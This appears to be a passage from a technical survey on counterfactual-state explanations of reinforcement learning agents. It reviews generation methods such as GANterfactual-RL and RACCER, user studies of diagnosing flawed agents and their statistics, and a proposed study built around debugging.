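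She should then rerun the search as well as the seed state, because a hard-coded rule that sends the taxi south in state 29 would fix the anomaly but no other fault. After a genuine repair of the untrained taxi at Red, she should see "pick up" in the seed state and in the two other states where a passenger is waiting at Red with a different destination. She should also see a flip wherever the taxi moves off the square.

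Finally, the developer should check that the repair hasn't caused damage elsewhere. *BXRL* warns that an explanation of a single action can overfit the episode it came from, and proposes measuring a behaviour across a fixed set of situations instead. For the stuck taxi, she could count in how many of the 400 states the policy drives into a wall. A fall from 30 to 2 would show that the repair has dealt with the wider problem, while a fall from 30 to 29 would mean that she has corrected one state and still has to explain the rest.

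## Whether people understand agents better with counterfactual states

A correct counterfactual state can still be useless if the person reading it draws the wrong conclusion. Elashkin and Grumberg report no user study of STACHE. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, which compares four other methods, lists the lack of a user study as a limitation of its own evaluation. User studies have tested other kinds of counterfactual state, mostly game images generated by neural networks.

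### How a network generates the images

Olson and colleagues split the policy network in two. The first part turns a game image into a list of 256 numbers, and the second turns that list into a probability for each action. To explain an action, they compress the list and change it as little as needed for the second part to give the foil action the highest probability. An encoder also summarises the original image in 16 numbers, and is trained to leave out information that another network could use to predict the agent's action. A generator then combines this summary with the new action probabilities to produce the altered image.

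In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) treat generating counterfactual states as image translation, like turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. They collect game images while the agent plays and group them by the action it chose. A generator learns to turn an image from one group into an image that would belong to another. A second network, the discriminator, assesses whether the result looks like a real game image and predicts which action the agent would take in it. The generator must also be able to translate the altered image back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. The method needs only game images and the agent's actions, so it works with black-box access to the agent.

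Neither method guarantees a flip. An exact search queries the policy in every state it returns, but these generators produce an image without checking it. When Huber and colleagues fed the images back to five agents, their own produced the requested action in 46% to 70% of cases, depending on the agent, and Olson's in only 17% to 28%. (They filled the agent's four-frame input with four copies of one image, which removes all motion and may have lowered both figures.)

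A reader can't check that a generated picture shows the smallest possible change. Olson and colleagues minimise a distance between lists of internal numbers, and small changes in those numbers can look strange on the screen. In one picture from the submarine game Seaquest, the generator drew two submarines, although its training images never contained more than one. The reader also has to find the change among thousands of pixels and decide what it means, whereas a minimal counterfactual state over named factors shows it directly, such as a destination changing from Yellow to Green.

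### Spotting a flawed agent

Olson's first study measured how real the images looked. Thirty people who were not machine learning experts played Space Invaders for five minutes and then rated 30 images from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real game images averaged 4.97, generated counterfactual states 4.00, and images from a stripped-down version of the network 1.93. A one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test found no significant difference between the real images and the counterfactual states (p = 0.458). That doesn't show that they looked equally real, and the gap of almost one point suggests that the counterfactual states looked less real.

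The second study had 60 participants, again non-experts, and two Space Invaders agents with almost equal scores. One agent could not see its own ship, because Olson and colleagues had masked that part of the screen. Participants watched a video of each agent and said which one was malfunctioning. They then studied 20 explanations, each with the original image, the altered image and a highlight of the difference. For each explanation, they ticked the objects the agent seemed to pay attention to. At the end they saw a chart of their own ticks and answered the question again.

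Half the participants saw generated states, and the other half saw the most similar real frame, out of 25 million, in which the agent had acted differently. The number who picked the flawed agent rose from 17 of 30 to 27 with generated states, but fell from 19 of 30 to 14 with real frames.

The paper's statistics are inconsistent. It gives p-values of both 0.0011 and 10⁻⁹ for the rise from 17 to 27. For the real frames, it reports a significant improvement in one place (p = 0.0009) and a non-significant decline in another (p = 0.1432). All four p-values come from Pearson's chi-square test, which assumes independent groups, but the same people answered before and after.

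The main result still holds when recalculated. McNemar's test, for paired answers, gives a p-value between 0.002 and 0.021 for the rise, depending on how many people switched from right to wrong. An ordinary chi-square test on the two groups' final answers, 27 against 14, gives a p-value of about 0.0003.

The decline with real frames suggests that relying on logged states is risky. Even 25 million frames often contained nothing close to the original, so the nearest one might show a different number of enemies or a game that had just restarted. Participants could not tell which of the many differences mattered.

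The method also made this particular flaw easy to notice, because the ship stayed in the same place in all ten states generated for the flawed agent. Huber and colleagues point out that participants didn't have to understand anything else about the agent. They also tested Olson's method on the same two agents and found that only 17% and 18% of the images produced the requested action. If the images in the study were similar, most participants reached the right answer even though most of the pictures they saw didn't produce the requested action.

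### Understanding strategies and predicting actions

Huber and colleagues set a harder task with three Pacman agents, which they trained on different rewards. The first agent received the game's normal points, which are highest for eating ghosts that have turned blue. The second was rewarded only for eating power pills, and the third only for avoiding death. Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, saw five game states for each agent with the action it chose in each, and picked the objects that mattered most to its strategy. They scored a point for each agent they got right.

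| Group | People | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| States and actions only | 30 | 0.80 |
| With Olson's images | 28 | 1.18 |
| With GANterfactual-RL images | 23 | 1.65 |

One-tailed Mann-Whitney tests compare the ranks of two groups' scores and look for a difference in one predicted direction. In these tests, the GANterfactual-RL group did significantly better than the group without explanations (p = 0.001) and the group with Olson's images (p = 0.038). The researchers had expected Olson's images to make people do worse than no explanation, so they tested for a decline and found no significant one (p = 0.953). The group with Olson's images did better than the group without explanations, but this test can't confirm an improvement.

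Exclusions may account for part of the difference. Each group started with 30 people, and Huber and colleagues excluded those who never looked at a counterfactual, wrote nonsense or rushed. The first rule could not apply to the group without explanations, which lost nobody, while the GANterfactual-RL group lost seven. The people who remained in the GANterfactual-RL group may have been more careful.

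Better understanding of the agents did not lead to better choices between them. Participants also chose which agent they would want to play for them if the aim was to score points or to survive, and no comparison between groups was significant (p = 0.536, 0.852 and 0.876). This choice requires knowing which strategy works best for the aim as well as what each agent pursues. In Pacman, an aggressive agent can score more by eating blue ghosts, but people often assume that an agent that survives longer scores more.

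The RACCER study used a similar design to compare RACCER's counterfactual states, which are reachable from the seed state, with those generated by GANterfactual-RL. Gajcin and Dusparic recruited 153 people through the crowdsourcing site Prolific and kept those who passed attention checks, 63 in the RACCER group and 58 in the GANterfactual-RL group. For each of two agents, participants studied ten states from the dragon-shooting grid world, each shown with two counterfactual states. They then predicted the agent's action in ten new states shown without explanations.

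The RACCER group predicted 76.19% of actions correctly and the GANterfactual-RL group 70.94% (p = 0.0185, one-tailed Mann-Whitney test), a difference of about one correct answer per person out of 20. The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show that either kind of counterfactual state helps. It may not even show that reachability helps, because GANterfactual-RL's states for this grid world often fail to produce the requested action, and the group that saw them may have been learning partly from false examples.

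Gajcin and Dusparic also asked participants which agent would suit someone who wanted to keep costs down and which would suit someone in a hurry. One agent walked around walls to save money, and the other chopped through them to save time. The RACCER group chose correctly in 53.17% of cases and the GANterfactual-RL group in 58.62%, where guessing would have scored 50%. The difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.6509). Two studies have now failed to show that one kind of counterfactual state helps people choose between agents more than another.

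### Locating the cause

Olson's participants also had to say which of four objects the flawed agent could not see. None of the 60 got this right from the videos. After the explanations, 60% of those shown generated states got it right, compared with 17% of those shown real frames. Guessing both the agent and the object would succeed 12.5% of the time, so participants shown real frames did barely better than chance.

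Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, tested diagnosis more directly. Their agent has to make coffee from odd ingredients in a simple two-dimensional world, and fails because someone has moved, removed or blocked an object. To explain a wrong action, one model predicts the state that would have followed the action the user wanted. A second model, trained on the agent's experience in reverse order, works back from there to a state, not necessarily the nearest, in which the agent would have been expected to take the action the user wanted.

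Seventy people recruited through Prolific saw a video of the failure and four snapshots, and 37 of them also saw a generated image beside each snapshot. Participants then diagnosed the failure by choosing one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a random answer had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

| What had changed | With generated images | Without |
|---|---|---|
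| A non-essential object was gone | 27.03% | 3.03% |
| An essential object had moved | 86.49% | 33.33% |
| Something blocked an essential object | 62.16% | 27.27% |
| An essential object was gone | 83.78% | 42.42% |
| All four | 64.86% | 26.52% |

Fisher's exact test gave p < 0.00001 for the combined result. That calculation treats each person's four answers as if they came from different people, but the difference is also significant in each scenario on its own, where each person answered once. The two groups took about the same time.

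The difference is large, but the comparison group had no explanation, and the task was unusually favourable to counterfactuals. The agents had trained in a room that never changed, and Singh and colleagues deliberately made them unable to cope with changes. A generated image would therefore tend to show the room as it used to be, and participants could find the answer by comparing it with the snapshot. Debugging the stuck taxi is a different task, because it involves looking for a fault in the policy rather than in the room.

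### Satisfaction

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it helped them. In the Pacman study, participants who saw Olson's images were less satisfied than those who saw no explanation (3.20 against 3.77 out of 5, p = 0.004), although their average score was higher. The GANterfactual-RL group had the best scores but was no more satisfied than the group without explanations (p = 0.996). Some participants complained about visual flaws in the images.

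Other results are more favourable. Singh and colleagues found higher satisfaction (p ≈ 0.0036), more trust (p ≈ 0.034) and less mental effort (p ≈ 0.0001) among people who saw the generated images. RACCER's participants rated its explanations more useful (p = 0.0057), complete (p = 0.0095) and detailed (p = 0.0190) than GANterfactual-RL's. They did not rate RACCER's explanations significantly more trustworthy, reliable or actionable, even though RACCER is meant to give advice that people can follow. The questionnaire covered seven qualities, and only the difference in usefulness remains significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

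People do not always prefer the nearest counterfactual either. In a pilot with 20 crowd workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that the counterfactuals people preferred matched those selected by proximity measures in only 63.81% of cases. The main study concerned credit applications, where people prefer changes they can make, so this figure is weak evidence of what a developer would find useful.

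### What a developer needs to find out

Finding the cause of a failure is the outcome closest to a developer's work. A developer who sees the taxi drive into a wall already knows that something is wrong, and she can submit the state to the policy to see its next action instead of predicting it. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that an agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal, so someone who examines them one at a time may still not understand the larger plan.

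Spotting a flawed agent matters more before anyone has noticed a fault, for example in acceptance testing or when a good average score hides a rare failure. Satisfaction matters mainly because developers may abandon a tool they dislike.

The studies above recruited students, local residents and crowd workers, so their results may not carry over to developers. A developer who knows how the state encoding and training work might gain more from a counterfactual state, because she can connect it to a possible bug, or less, because she could have found the same change in action with a few queries of her own.

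### A test modelled on debugging

Researchers could adapt a test that Mark Towers (2025) proposes in his Southampton thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*. In the test, which is inspired by debugging, people see an explanation of an unknown agent's behaviour and have to identify the agent's goal. The reward used in training provides the correct answer.

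In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) ran this test with 100 people recruited through Prolific, using four Ms. Pacman agents. The agents' goals were to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, and to lose a life as quickly as possible. Each participant answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation, none of which was a counterfactual state.

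| Explanation | Correct goal (chance: 25%) |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar past situation | 53.0% |
| Summary of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The reward summary did better than chance largely because only the agent that tried to lose a life expected negative rewards, so participants could recognise it from the minus sign. Towers and colleagues also found that participants were often overconfident, and that their ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. When the explanation described the next action, more confident answers were less often right.

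A study of minimal counterfactual states would need a different question, because policies with different goals can have the same nearest states where the action changes. Planted faults would be a better test. Researchers could train one taxi network without the destination input, another without the penalty for illegal pick-ups and a third for too short a time, and swap row and column in a fourth after training. Developers would see a single-step anomaly and have to identify the fault that caused it.

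One group would get the minimal counterfactual set. A second would get black-box access to the agent, which a developer already has, but no counterfactual search. A third could get the same number of states that change the agent's action but are further from the original state, to test whether closeness helps.

A study would need about 26 developers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 27% to 65%, about what Singh and colleagues found. A rise from 45% to 60% would still be useful in practice, but detecting it would take about 170 per group if each developer diagnoses only one fault.
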